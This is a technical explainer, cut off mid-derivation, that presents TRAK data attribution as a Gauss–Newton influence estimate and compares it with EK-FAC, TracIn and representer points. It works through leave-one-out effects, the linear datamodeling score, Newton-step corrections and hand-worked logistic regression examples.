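# TRAK as a Gauss–Newton influence estimate: its derivation, and how it compares with EK-FAC, TracIn and representer points

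## What an attribution score estimates

Training data attribution traces a trained model's outputs back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method takes a model, its training set and one output, such as an image classifier's confidence that a photograph shows a cat. It gives each training example an attribution score, which estimates how much that example raised or lowered the output. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, select training data and explain individual errors.

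TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) is an attribution method that Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed for large neural networks. It treats a trained network as a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients. With the right notation, TRAK and three rival methods are versions of one formula, though they look quite different. EK-FAC influence functions approximate the curvature of the training loss layer by layer, TracIn adds up products of gradients over the course of training, and representer points divide a prediction among the training examples using only the network's last layer.

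### The leave-one-out effect

Write S for the training set of n examples z₁, …, zₙ, θ*(S) for the parameters that training on S produces, and f(z; θ) for the model output on an example z. The leave-one-out effect of zᵢ on z is

f(z; θ*(S)) − f(z; θ*(S without zᵢ)),

the output after training on everything minus the output after retraining without zᵢ. A positive value means that zᵢ raised the output.

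Measuring this directly takes one retraining per example. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on 50,000 examples of QNLI, a question-answering task, so exact leave-one-out effects there would need 50,000 more fine-tuning runs. Even that would not be enough, because results from identical data also vary with the random starting point or the order of the examples. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this noise for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For the median test image, the random seed caused 3.43 times as much variance in the output as the choice of random training subset. Removing one image changes the output far less than swapping one random subset for another, so comparing one run with the image and one without it would show mostly noise.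 Attribution methods are therefore designed to predict the result of retraining from models that already exist.

### The margin and its loss

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct class of an example. The output to explain will be the margin,

f = log(p / (1 − p)),

which is zero at p = ½ and grows without limit as the model becomes sure of the right answer. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), and the usual training loss for classifiers, −log p, becomes

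L = log(1 + exp(−f)).

This is the loss of a logistic regression. The identity holds for any number of classes because the loss depends on the model only through p. Park and colleagues use it to reduce a thousand-class problem to a two-class one. They also have a practical reason to explain the margin instead of the loss, since earlier theory and experiments had found that sums of per-example contributions predict the margin well, whereas the loss is a strongly curved function of the parameters.

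The derivative of L with respect to f is −(1 − p). Call the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters the gradient feature, g(z). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is then

∇L = −(1 − p) g.

When the model classifies an example correctly with p = 0.99, the example's loss gradient is one hundredth the size of its gradient feature g. In a linear classifier with labels y = ±1, the margin is y θᵀx, so g is the label times the input.

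### Where curvature comes in

A short calculus argument links these gradients to retraining. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, set it out for the loss on a test example, and it works the same way for the margin. Give zᵢ a little extra weight ε in the training objective. At the new optimum the total gradient must still be zero:

Σⱼ ∇L(zⱼ) + ε ∇L(zᵢ) = 0.

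Differentiating at ε = 0 shows how the optimal parameters move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Removing zᵢ means setting ε = −1, so to first order the parameters shift by H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ). The leave-one-out effect on the margin of z is then approximately

g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ).

This is the influence function, though papers differ over its sign and over whether H is a sum or an average. Taking a Newton step on the loss with the example removed adds a denominator to the formula. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. A network's Hessian can have zero or negative eigenvalues, and with millions of parameters it is too large to store or invert, so practical methods replace it with something else.

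Differentiating the loss twice splits the Hessian into two sums:

H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) ∇²f(zᵢ).

The sum on the left is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It contains only first derivatives of the model, and its weights are never negative, so its eigenvalues are never negative either. The other sum contains the model's second derivatives. In a linear classifier these are zero, so the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Hessian.

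It is less clear how much dropping these terms matters for a network. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between the two matrices by the size of the residuals, which here are the factors 1 − pᵢ, so the gap shrinks as the model fits its data. This is a strong argument for least-squares regression, where the residuals shrink while the part that stays keeps its full weight. It is weaker for the logistic loss, because the remaining weights p(1 − p) go to zero as fast as the dropped weights 1 − p when p approaches 1. A good fit therefore makes both sums small, and their ratio depends on how sharply the margin curves as the parameters change.

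We can also choose where to split the model. The formula above splits it at the margin, but it is more common to split it at the logits, the raw scores for each class before the model turns them into probabilities. The two splits give the same matrix only when there are two classes.

### Three sets of weights

The cut at the logits has a statistical meaning. As Kunstner and colleagues explain, it makes the Gauss–Newton matrix equal to the Fisher information matrix, which averages the outer product ∇L ∇Lᵀ over labels sampled from the model's own predictions. Many implementations use the labels in the training set instead. That gives the empirical Fisher matrix,

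Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ) ∇L(zᵢ)ᵀ = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)² gᵢgᵢᵀ.

One can also drop the weights altogether, which leaves the gradient Gram matrix Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ. TRAK inverts this one, after a random projection has shortened the gradients. All three matrices add up the same outer products, and only the weight on each differs:

| Matrix | Weight on g gᵀ | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
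| Empirical Fisher | (1 − p)² | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Gradient Gram | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Matrix names in the literature are unreliable. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, complains that researchers often call the empirical Fisher matrix the Fisher matrix or even the Gauss–Newton matrix, though in general it equals neither.

For a single example, the Gauss–Newton and empirical Fisher weights agree only at p = ½. Their sums over a dataset can still be equal if the model's probabilities match the label frequencies. For example, a two-class model might give class A probability 0.9 on ten examples with the same input. If nine are labelled A and one is labelled B, the empirical Fisher weights sum to 9 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.9, and the Gauss–Newton weights sum to 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. If all ten are labelled A, the empirical Fisher sum falls to 0.1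 while the Gauss–Newton sum stays at 0.9.

That arithmetic underlies a disagreement. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) see a fundamental similarity between TRAK and influence functions built on the empirical Fisher, because both matrices approach the true Fisher matrix as the training data come to represent the underlying distribution. Kunstner and colleagues think the conditions for such agreement are unlikely to hold in practice. Their caution about the matrices seems right for a network that has fitted nearly all its training labels, because the empirical Fisher then takes most of its curvature from the few examples the network still gets wrong. This does not necessarily spoil the attribution scores, since their order can change only if the matrix changes by more than a constant factor.

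### The common template

Write C for whichever curvature matrix a method uses. The basic score is

score(z, zᵢ) = g(z)ᵀ C⁻¹ g(zᵢ) × wᵢ,

that is, test gradient, inverse curvature, training gradient and a weight. The weight is usually 1 − pᵢ, the factor that turns a margin gradient into a loss gradient. Some methods also divide by a normalizing term, and some add up the scores from several checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training. Wang and colleagues write influence functions, TRAK and TracIn in nearly this form; TracIn corresponds to replacing C with the identity matrix and summing over checkpoints with the learning rates as weights.

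C may not be invertible. Each of the three matrices above is a sum of n outer products, so its rank is at most n, and it is singular when the network has more parameters than training examples. The usual remedies are damping, which adds a small multiple λ of the identity to C before inverting it, and projecting the gradients to a lower dimension.

If C is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, the middle of the template, K(z, z′) = g(z)ᵀ C⁻¹ g(z′), is a kernel, meaning a symmetric measure of similarity between two examples that behaves like a dot product. C⁻¹ then factors as AᵀA, so K is the ordinary dot product of A g(z) and A g(z′). The raw Hessian of a network may fail this condition. Two examples are similar in this sense if a small change of the parameters tends to move both margins in the same direction. Similar examples need not look alike, and even identical inputs can have negative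 similarity. In a linear classifier, this happens when two identical inputs have opposite labels, because their gradient features are then exactly opposite.

The curvature matrix determines how much gradient agreement counts in each direction. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the result as a dot product in a distorted space, with the most weight on the flattest directions of the loss. If the curvature is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, the same gradient agreement counts a hundred times more along the flatter one. This suits a leave-one-out estimate because many other examples already constrain the parameters in the steep direction.

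The score itself is not symmetric, because it multiplies the similarity by wᵢ, which depends only on the training example. A closely matching training example therefore gets a low score if the model already fits it almost perfectly.

### Checking scores against retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced together with TRAK. It measures how well the attribution scores predict the outputs of models trained on random parts of the data. Their procedure runs as follows:

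1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each half its size.
2. Train five models on each subset and average their margins on a test example z.
3. Predict each subset's margin by adding up the attribution scores, for z, of the training examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 100 averaged margins and the 100 sums, meaning the correlation of their ranks.
5. Average the result over many test examples (2,000 in their experiments).

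A value of 1 means that the sums rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and scores unrelated to the outputs give about 0. The same 500 trained models work for every test example and every method under comparison, so the test needs far less compute than leave-one-out retraining on all but tiny datasets.

The LDS depends only on ranks, so it doesn't measure the size of effects. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the order of the sums unchanged. So does adding a constant to every score, because all subsets have equal size and every sum shifts by the same amount. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still be wrong by a large factor about the effect of removing one example. A large error on one example also has little effect on the LDS when each sum runs over thousands of examples. Because this kind of test concerns the removal of groups, *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) calls its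 ground truth expected leave-some-out retraining.

Training on halves of the data also changes the target. Park and colleagues note that the difference between the average output with an example and the average output without it is approximately the example's leave-one-out effect averaged over random subsets. This average can be far from the effect on the full dataset. Suppose an image appears twice in the training set. Removing one copy from the full set changes almost nothing, but a random half that contains one copy lacks the other about half the time, and then removing the copy matters. High scores for both copies would therefore be right for the LDS even though they would be wrong as estimates of leave-one-out effects on the full dataset.

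Adding up scores also assumes that examples act independently. Four training examples could form two pairs, with an output that is 1 when a subset of two contains one member of each pair and 0 otherwise. All four examples have the same average effect, so every subset of two gets the same predicted sum, yet four of the six subsets give 1 and two give 0. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that different functions of the subset can share one set of scores. When examples interact this strongly, even knowing their individual effects exactly would not produce a high LDS.

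Seed noise pulls the measured LDS towards zero. Vary and colleagues show that it shrinks an ordinary correlation by the factor 1/√(1 + r/R), where r is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance and R is the number of training runs per subset. They also show that rank correlations shrink in a similar way when predictions and outputs are roughly Gaussian. With five runs per subset, a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as about 0.39 on CIFAR-10, where they estimate r at 3.43, and about 0.49 on QNLI, where they estimate it at 0.19. An LDS is therefore much more reliable for comparing methods on the same set of retrained models than for comparing results across datasets.

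## Removing one example from a logistic regression with one Newton step

Logistic regression has no seed noise because its loss is convex, so training ends at the same optimum from any starting point, provided that an optimum exists. Refitting without an example therefore gives its exact leave-one-out effect. *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) avoids the refitting by measuring each observation's effect with quantities that an ordinary fit already produces. Statistical packages still avoid it. For example, SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* uses a one-step estimate to measure how far the coefficients move when an observation is deleted. TRAK starts from the same one-step estimate.

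### From the optimum to the formula

In a linear classifier the margin of example j is gⱼᵀθ, where gⱼ is the label times the input. Suppose that the total loss has a minimum at θ* and that its Hessian there, H = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) gⱼgⱼᵀ, is invertible. At the minimum the gradients of the individual losses cancel:

Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ) gⱼ = 0.

Now delete example i. At θ* the loss on the remaining examples has the gradient −Σⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − pⱼ) gⱼ. Because the full sum is zero, this equals (1 − pᵢ) gᵢ, so we can read the slope of the remaining loss off the deleted example alone. The remaining Hessian is the old one minus a single outer product:

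H₋ᵢ = H − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ.

Newton's method minimizes a function by replacing it with the quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current point, then jumping to the minimum of that quadratic. The jump is minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient. One jump from θ* gives

θ₋ᵢ ≈ θ* − H₋ᵢ⁻¹ gᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

As it stands, this needs a new matrix inverse for every example. The Sherman–Morrison identity, which gives the inverse of a matrix after subtracting one outer product, removes that cost. Here we need only the vector H₋ᵢ⁻¹gᵢ, and a guess is enough to find it. Try c H⁻¹gᵢ for some number c:

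H₋ᵢ (c H⁻¹gᵢ) = c gᵢ − c pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) (gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ) gᵢ = c (1 − hᵢ) gᵢ,

where

hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

The right-hand side equals gᵢ when c = 1/(1 − hᵢ), so H₋ᵢ⁻¹gᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). Substituting this and multiplying by the test example's gradient feature gives Pregibon's estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

f(z; θ*) − f(z; θ₋ᵢ) ≈ g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ).

The algebra is exact and the margin is linear in θ, so the only approximation is stopping after one Newton step. Park and colleagues give the same derivation in an appendix and extend it to models that add a separate constant to each example's margin. The constant changes pᵢ but not the margin's gradient, so the formula stays the same.

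### Leverage and the influence function

The quantity hᵢ is the leverage of example i, the share of the curvature in its own direction that the example itself supplies. It lies between 0 and 1. In a fit without regularization the leverages add up to the number of parameters d, because

Σᵢ hᵢ = trace(H⁻¹ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ) = trace(H⁻¹H) = d.

The average leverage is therefore d/n. If an example has leverage 1, it is the only source of curvature in some direction. Without it, the remaining data don't determine the parameters, and the formula divides by zero.

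A high leverage doesn't by itself mean a large effect, since the formula also contains 1 − pᵢ. statsmodels' *Influence Measures for GLM Logit* fits a three-parameter model to the 39 observations Pregibon used, so the average leverage is 0.077. Observation 31 has a leverage of 0.246, but its Cook's distance, a standard measure of how far the whole set of coefficients moves when an observation is removed, is only 0.055. Observation 4 has a Cook's distance of 0.429 despite a leverage of only 0.087, because the model fits it very badly.

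Setting the denominator 1 − hᵢ to 1 gives the influence function, g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ (1 − pᵢ). Both estimates use the same gradient, but the Newton step uses the curvature of the remaining data, while the influence function uses the curvature of the full dataset, including example i. The influence function therefore overstates how strongly the remaining data constrain the parameters, and its estimate is smaller than the Newton estimate by a factor of 1 − hᵢ.

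### The two-group example

We can check this by hand on a dataset of 30 examples with two features, fitting the model without regularization. Group A has 10 examples with input (1, 0), of which 7 have the label +1 and 3 have the label −1. Group B has 20 examples with input (0, 1), of which 18 have the label +1 and 2 have the label −1. The test point has input (1, 1) and label +1, so its margin is θ₁ + θ₂.

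Each parameter affects only one group. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of +1 equals the share of +1 labels in the group, which is 0.7 in A and 0.9 in B. The fitted parameters are therefore

θ₁ = log(7/3) ≈ 0.847 and θ₂ = log 9 ≈ 2.197,

and the test margin is log 21 ≈ 3.045. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1 and 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8.

Take one negative example out of group A. Refitting on 7 positives and 2 negatives gives θ₁ = log(7/2), so the exact effect is log(7/3) − log(7/2) = log(2/3) ≈ −0.405. For the estimates, the example's gradient feature is (−1, 0), its correct-class probability is 0.3, and its leverage is 0.21/2.1 = 0.1. The influence function is (−1/2.1) × 0.7 ≈ −0.333, and dividing by 0.9 gives the Newton estimate, −0.370. All examples with the same group and label behave alike, so four rows cover the whole dataset:

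| Removed example | p | Leverage | Exact effect | Newton step | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, label +1 | 0.7 | 0.10 | +0.154 | +0.159 | +0.143 |
| A, label −1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.405 | −0.370 | −0.333 |
| B, label +1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | +0.057 | +0.058 | +0.056 |
| B, label −1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.693 | −0.526 | −0.500 |

The minus signs in the table come from gᵢ, which contains the label. Park and colleagues' printed formula for binary logistic regression uses the raw input xᵢ instead of gᵢ, although their labels are ±1. Positives and negatives in group A have the same raw input, so the printed formula gives +0.370 for a negative example, as if it had raised the test margin. Raw inputs also violate the stationarity condition, since the sum for group A is 7 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.2. With signed inputs it is 2.1 − 2.1 = 0, as the condition requires. Multiplying xᵢ by its label corrects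 the formula. The Hessian and the leverages don't change, because the sign cancels in gᵢgᵢᵀ. No correction is needed when the model output is the margin of the correct class, since its gradient already contains the label.

The examples rank in the same order in all three columns of effects, but the sizes of the effects differ, most for the negatives in group B. For those, the Newton estimate is 24% too small and the influence function estimate is 28% too small. For positives, the Newton estimate is 3% too large in group A and 2% too large in group B.

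The exact solution explains the influence-function column. If we remove a fraction t of the weight of one negative in group B, the optimum moves to log(18/(2 − t)). This curve has slope 1/2 at t = 0 and gets steeper as t grows. The influence function extends the initial slope to t = 1 and gives a change of 0.5, while the curve rises by log 2 ≈ 0.693. The other influence-function values, 1/7, 1/3 and 1/18, are likewise one divided by the number of examples in the group that have the removed example's label.

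The Newton step multiplies these values by 10/9 in group A and 20/19 in group B, whatever the label. The factor that would make them exact depends on the label, and in B it is 1.386 for a negative and 1.029 for a positive. The Newton step misses this difference because it uses the curvature at the old parameters, which is 19 × 0.09 = 1.71 for the remaining 19 examples in B whichever label is removed. After a negative is removed, the predicted probability of +1 at the new optimum is 18/19 and the curvature falls to 0.95, so the parameter moves further than the quadratic predicts. After a positive is removed, the curvature rises to 1.79 at the new optimum, so the step is slightly too large. A second Newton step, with the curvature recomputed, would change the estimate for the negative from −0.526 to −0.681.

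This matches the advice in statsmodels that one-step estimates usually capture small changes accurately and underestimate large ones, but still make influential observations easy to see.

### When one step is accurate

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) splits the error of the influence function into the gap between the exact effect and the Newton step, and the gap between the Newton step and the influence function. For a negative example in group B, the total error is −0.193, of which −0.167 comes from stopping after one step and −0.026 from the missing denominator. For a negative example in group A, the two parts are almost equal, at −0.035 and −0.037.

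For models with a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² they bound the error of the Newton step by

n k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³.

Here k is the number of removed examples, C_f bounds how fast the output changes with the parameters, C_H bounds how fast each example's Hessian changes, C_ℓ is the largest gradient of any example's loss, and σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For a quadratic loss, C_H is zero and one Newton step is exact.

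In practice the Newton step was much more accurate than this bound suggests. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups of examples from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They made most of the groups coherent, for instance by clustering, so that removing them would change the model a lot. The influence function ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effects. The Newton step came close to the exact effects on most of the datasets where they computed it.

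Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, explain why the older bounds are so loose. The proofs assume a minimum curvature over the whole range of parameters. Unregularized logistic regression has no such minimum because p(1 − p) goes to zero as the parameters grow. A ridge penalty guarantees one, but the bound then scales with 1/λ³. They calculate that, for the small penalties that work best on test data, this bound grows with n when it should shrink.

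They replace the global assumption with conditions near the Newton step itself. Call the estimated parameters θ_NS. The conditions, here in their simplest form, are:

1. For every θ on the line from θ* to θ_NS, the change in the remaining Hessian since θ*, multiplied by the Newton step, is a vector of length at most C_h.
2. Within a radius r of θ_NS, the remaining loss has a curvature of at least 1/C_op in every direction.
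3. C_h C_op is less than r.

The remaining loss then has a local minimum within a distance C_h C_op of θ_NS, and for a convex loss this is the retrained model. If the loss were quadratic, its gradient at θ_NS would be zero, so any remaining gradient comes from the change in the Hessian along the Newton step and is at most C_h. The curvature around θ_NS is at least 1/C_op, so the loss must start rising within a distance C_h C_op in every direction.

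The two-group example meets these conditions when we remove a negative from B. The curvature falls from 1.71 to 1.10 along a step of length 0.526, so C_h ≈ 0.322. Within a radius of 0.44 the curvature stays above 0.739, so by the theorem the true optimum lies within 0.322/0.739 ≈ 0.436 of the estimate; the actual distance is 0.167. If group B had 19 positives and a single negative, removing that negative would leave only positives, and θ₂ would go to infinity. The Newton formula would still return −1.05, but no radius would satisfy the conditions.

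To see how the errors scale, Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse logistic regression with independent Gaussian features, assuming that both d and k are much smaller than √n. Up to logarithmic factors, the distances between the parameter vectors are:

| Distance | Random set of k examples | Worst set of k examples |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | kd/n² | (kd + k²)/n² |
| Influence function to Newton step | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |

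These upper and lower bounds match, so the difference between the methods doesn't come from a looser proof for one of them. For a single example, the Newton error is about d/n² and the gap to the influence function is about d√d/n². Removing one example moves the parameters by roughly √d/n in this setting, so the relative errors are √d/n and d/n. The second is the average leverage, as expected for an estimate that omits a factor of 1 − hᵢ. The Newton step is therefore better by a factor of about √d, which is a large advantage with 500 parameters and hardly any with the two in the hand calculation. For the worst sets with k well above d, both distances scale as k²/n², and the theory no longer shows a difference between the methods.

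They removed random sets of increasing size from a synthetic dataset with 65,536 examples and 512 features, and from the training data of a sentiment classifier for IMDB film reviews that took fixed BERT embeddings as input. In both cases, the Newton step was substantially closer to full retraining than the influence function was, and the difference grew with set size.

For a non-convex loss, the theorem still guarantees a local minimum near the Newton step, but training may converge to a different one. For penalties with kinks, such as those that set whole blocks of coefficients to zero, *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (2026) treats the Newton error as an additional term and proves no general bound for it.

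### As many parameters as examples

The table of rates assumes far more examples than parameters, which keeps leverages small. When d is comparable to n, the average leverage d/n is large enough that omitting the denominator can account for most of the influence function's error. If a group in the two-group example had only two positives and two negatives, removing a negative would change θ from 0 to log 2. The exact effect would be −0.693 and the influence function −0.500, the same as for a negative in group B. But each example would now have a leverage of 0.25, making the Newton estimate −0.667. The denominator therefore closes most of the gap with four examples per parameter, compared with about a seventh with 20. It closes so much here partly because p(1 − p) is almost flat around p = ½.

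Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Newfluence*, prove a general version for the effect on test loss, in models with a smooth, strongly convex penalty and Gaussian inputs. If n and the number of parameters grow in proportion, the influence function converges to (1 − hᵢ) times the true effect. The remainder is of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors, while the true effect can be as large as about 1/√n. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ therefore removes the leading error. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) uses a closely related formula for the effect on the parameters, built on the Hessian without example i. The formula's remainder also shrinks like 1/n up to logarithmic factors.

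The one-step error, which dominated in group B, is negligible here because the inputs are random and high-dimensional. Such inputs are nearly orthogonal, so deleting one example barely changes the predictions on the others or their curvature. In group B, all the remaining examples share a single direction, so their probabilities move together.

Zou and colleagues tested the correction on simulated logistic regressions with twice as many parameters as examples. Under a weak penalty, the leverages averaged about 0.69, based on the degrees of freedom they report, so the influence function would recover less than a third of a typical effect. It still ranked the training examples fairly well. Kendall's τ, a correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, was 0.88 against the true effects, compared with 0.99 or higher for the corrected estimate. Under a strong penalty, the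 average leverage fell to about 0.05 and both rankings were perfect.

### Adding up Newton estimates

Removing a whole set of examples with one Newton step requires a new inverse for each set, and the result is no longer a sum of individual scores. As a compromise, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes computing the Newton estimate for each example separately and adding up the results. For logistic regression, each estimate is the example's influence function divided by 1 − hᵢ.

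Summing the single-example estimates misses the curvature that the removed examples share. Removing two negatives from group A leaves 7 positives and 1 negative, so the exact effect is log(1/3) ≈ −1.099. The influence function gives −0.667, the rescaled version −0.741, and a Newton step for the pair −0.833. Koh and colleagues showed that the Newton estimate for m identical copies is their total influence divided by 1 − m hᵢ, where hᵢ is the leverage of one copy. The divisor here is 1 − 0.2, but the rescaled version uses 1 − 0.1 because each copy's leverage is computed with the other copy still in the data.

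Identical copies are the unfavourable case, because the error bound for rescaled influence functions depends on how much the curvature of different examples overlaps. Random inputs in high dimensions overlap little. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs and n a constant factor larger than d, the gap between the rescaled sum and the full Newton step is at most of order k²√d/n² times the length of the output's gradient. A comparable earlier guarantee for influence functions has d⁴ in place of √d. Some of that difference comes from looser proofs, but rescaled influence functions are also more accurate in the experiments.

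Those experiments used logistic regression on fixed embeddings of images, text and sound. The five main datasets ranged from 4.7 examples per feature, for photographs of cats and dogs, to 0.9, for photographs of dogs and fish. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and found that the rescaled predictions were nearly always close to the effects of retraining, while influence functions typically underestimated them. On the IMDB reviews, influence functions were accurate with many examples per feature and got worse as the researchers discarded data. On the dogs and fish, they became accurate only under strong regularization, which lowers the leverages. In another test, the researchers added a mislabelled test image of a car or truck to the training set and predicted how removing it again would change the model's output for that image. Such an image naturally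 has high leverage, and the influence function again underestimated the effect.

Large random removals need a further correction, because removing a fraction k/n of the data also removes about that fraction of the total curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) therefore multiply the rescaled sum by n/(n − k). In their experiments, the result was about as accurate as the Newton step and clearly more accurate than the rescaled sum alone. The factor is the same for all sets of equal size, so it cannot affect the LDS.

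Leverages can change the order of the scores because they differ between examples. When they are all similar, leaving out the denominator, as TRAK does, shrinks every score by about the same factor and preserves the order. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest this is why the influence function's predictions in the study by Koh and colleagues were too small but well correlated with the actual effects. In the cats and dogs data, the leverages evidently differed too much to preserve the order. Different ways of choosing which examples to remove produced different relationships between predicted and actual effects, and the influence function ranked whole sets of examples in the wrong order.

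## How TRAK turns a neural network into a logistic regression on gradients

The Newton formula for removing an example applies to models whose margin is linear in the parameters. A neural network's margin is not linear, so Park and colleagues replace the trained network with a linear approximation and apply the formula to that. The name TRAK refers to the kernel of this linear model, the dot product g(z)ᵀg(z′) of two gradient features. Long called it the after kernel in *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) because its gradients come from the end of training, whereas the better-known neural tangent kernel uses gradients from the start.

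### Linearizing the margin

Near the trained parameters θ*, the first-order Taylor expansion of the margin is

f̂(z; θ) = f(z; θ*) + g(z)ᵀ(θ − θ*).

The gradient feature g(z) is computed once, at θ*, and stays fixed as θ varies. Collecting the terms that don't contain θ gives

f̂(zᵢ; θ) = gᵢᵀθ + bᵢ, with bᵢ = f(zᵢ; θ*) − gᵢᵀθ*.

If we put this margin into the training loss, training becomes the problem of minimizing

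Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−(gᵢᵀθ + bᵢ))).

This is a logistic regression with the gradients gᵢ as inputs and a fixed offset bᵢ for each example. Every label is +1, since the margin already accounts for the correct class. (The multi-class version that Park and colleagues print has the wrong sign on bᵢ.)

The Newton step should start from a solution to this new problem, so the network's trained parameters θ* should be one. At θ*, the linear margin has the same value and gradient as the network's margin, so the gradient of the total loss is −Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) gᵢ in both problems. If training ended where this gradient is zero, θ* is also a stationary point of the linearized loss. Because the linearized loss is convex, θ* is a global minimum of that loss, even if θ* is only a saddle point of the network's own loss. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, also show that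 the two solutions coincide under their assumptions.

### What the offsets do

The offset bᵢ is constant in θ, so it affects the gradient and Hessian of the loss only through the probability pᵢ. At θ*, gᵢᵀθ* + bᵢ equals the network's margin, so pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. TRAK takes pᵢ from the network's output and never computes bᵢ.

A small change to the two-group example shows why the offsets still belong in the derivation. If we write the weight for group B as w² and train w, the fitted predictions stay the same, with w² = log 9 ≈ 2.197 and w ≈ 1.482, but the margin becomes a nonlinear function of the parameter. A positive example in group B has the gradient feature 2w ≈ 2.965. Multiplying that by w gives 4.394, twice the true margin, and the offset of −2.197 corrects it. Without the offset, the linear model would assign this example a probability of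 0.988 instead of 0.9.

### Why the Hessian becomes the Gauss–Newton matrix

Because the second derivatives of the linear margin are zero, the Hessian of the linearized loss is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ. This equals the Gauss–Newton matrix of the original network when the margin is treated as the network's output. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* derives the Gauss–Newton matrix this way, by linearizing the model and then taking the Hessian.

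One can therefore get the same influence estimate either by linearizing the network and computing the linear model's exact influence function, or by keeping the network and replacing its Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. A Newton step on the linearized problem differs only in dividing this estimate by 1 − hᵢ, where the leverage hᵢ is now computed from gradient features. Park and colleagues mention the Gauss–Newton influence function as an alternative motivation for their estimator.

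In the version of the example with w², the Gauss–Newton matrix has the entry 1.8 × 2.965² ≈ 15.82 for group B. For a removed negative, the influence function is

2.965 × (−2.965) × 0.9 / 15.82 = −0.5,

the same as in the original example. The factors of 2w cancel, and with them any trace of how we wrote the weight. In general, a smooth and invertible change of parameters multiplies every gradient feature by the same matrix, which cancels against the inverse in the middle of the formula. The Newton estimate on the linearized problem is likewise still −0.526.

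A Newton step on the network's actual loss doesn't have this property. With all 30 examples present, the second-derivative terms in group B cancel, so the Hessian is also 15.82. They no longer cancel once we delete a negative example. The remaining examples have a Gauss–Newton curvature of 15.03 but a Hessian of 13.23, and using the Hessian changes the estimate from −0.526 to −0.598. That happens to be closer to the exact effect of −0.693, but if we write the weight as √v instead of w², the same procedure gives −0.425, which is further away. The Gauss–Newton estimate is −0.526 in all three versions.

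Linearizing at the margin falls between two extremes that Park and colleagues describe. With no linearization, the Newton step has to handle all the network's nonlinearity, as in the usual influence function based on the full Hessian. Linearizing the loss itself would make the training objective linear in the parameters, leaving no curvature to invert. Linearizing only the margin simplifies the network but keeps the curvature, because the loss is a curved but convex function of the margin.

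The method also works for other losses that are convex in the chosen output. The negative derivative of the loss with respect to that output then replaces the factor 1 − pᵢ.

### More than two classes

For a classifier with C classes, let s_c be the logit of class c and y the correct class. The margin can be written as

f = s_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(s_j),

and its gradient is

g = ∇s_y − Σ_{j≠y} ρ_j ∇s_j, with ρ_j = p_j/(1 − p).

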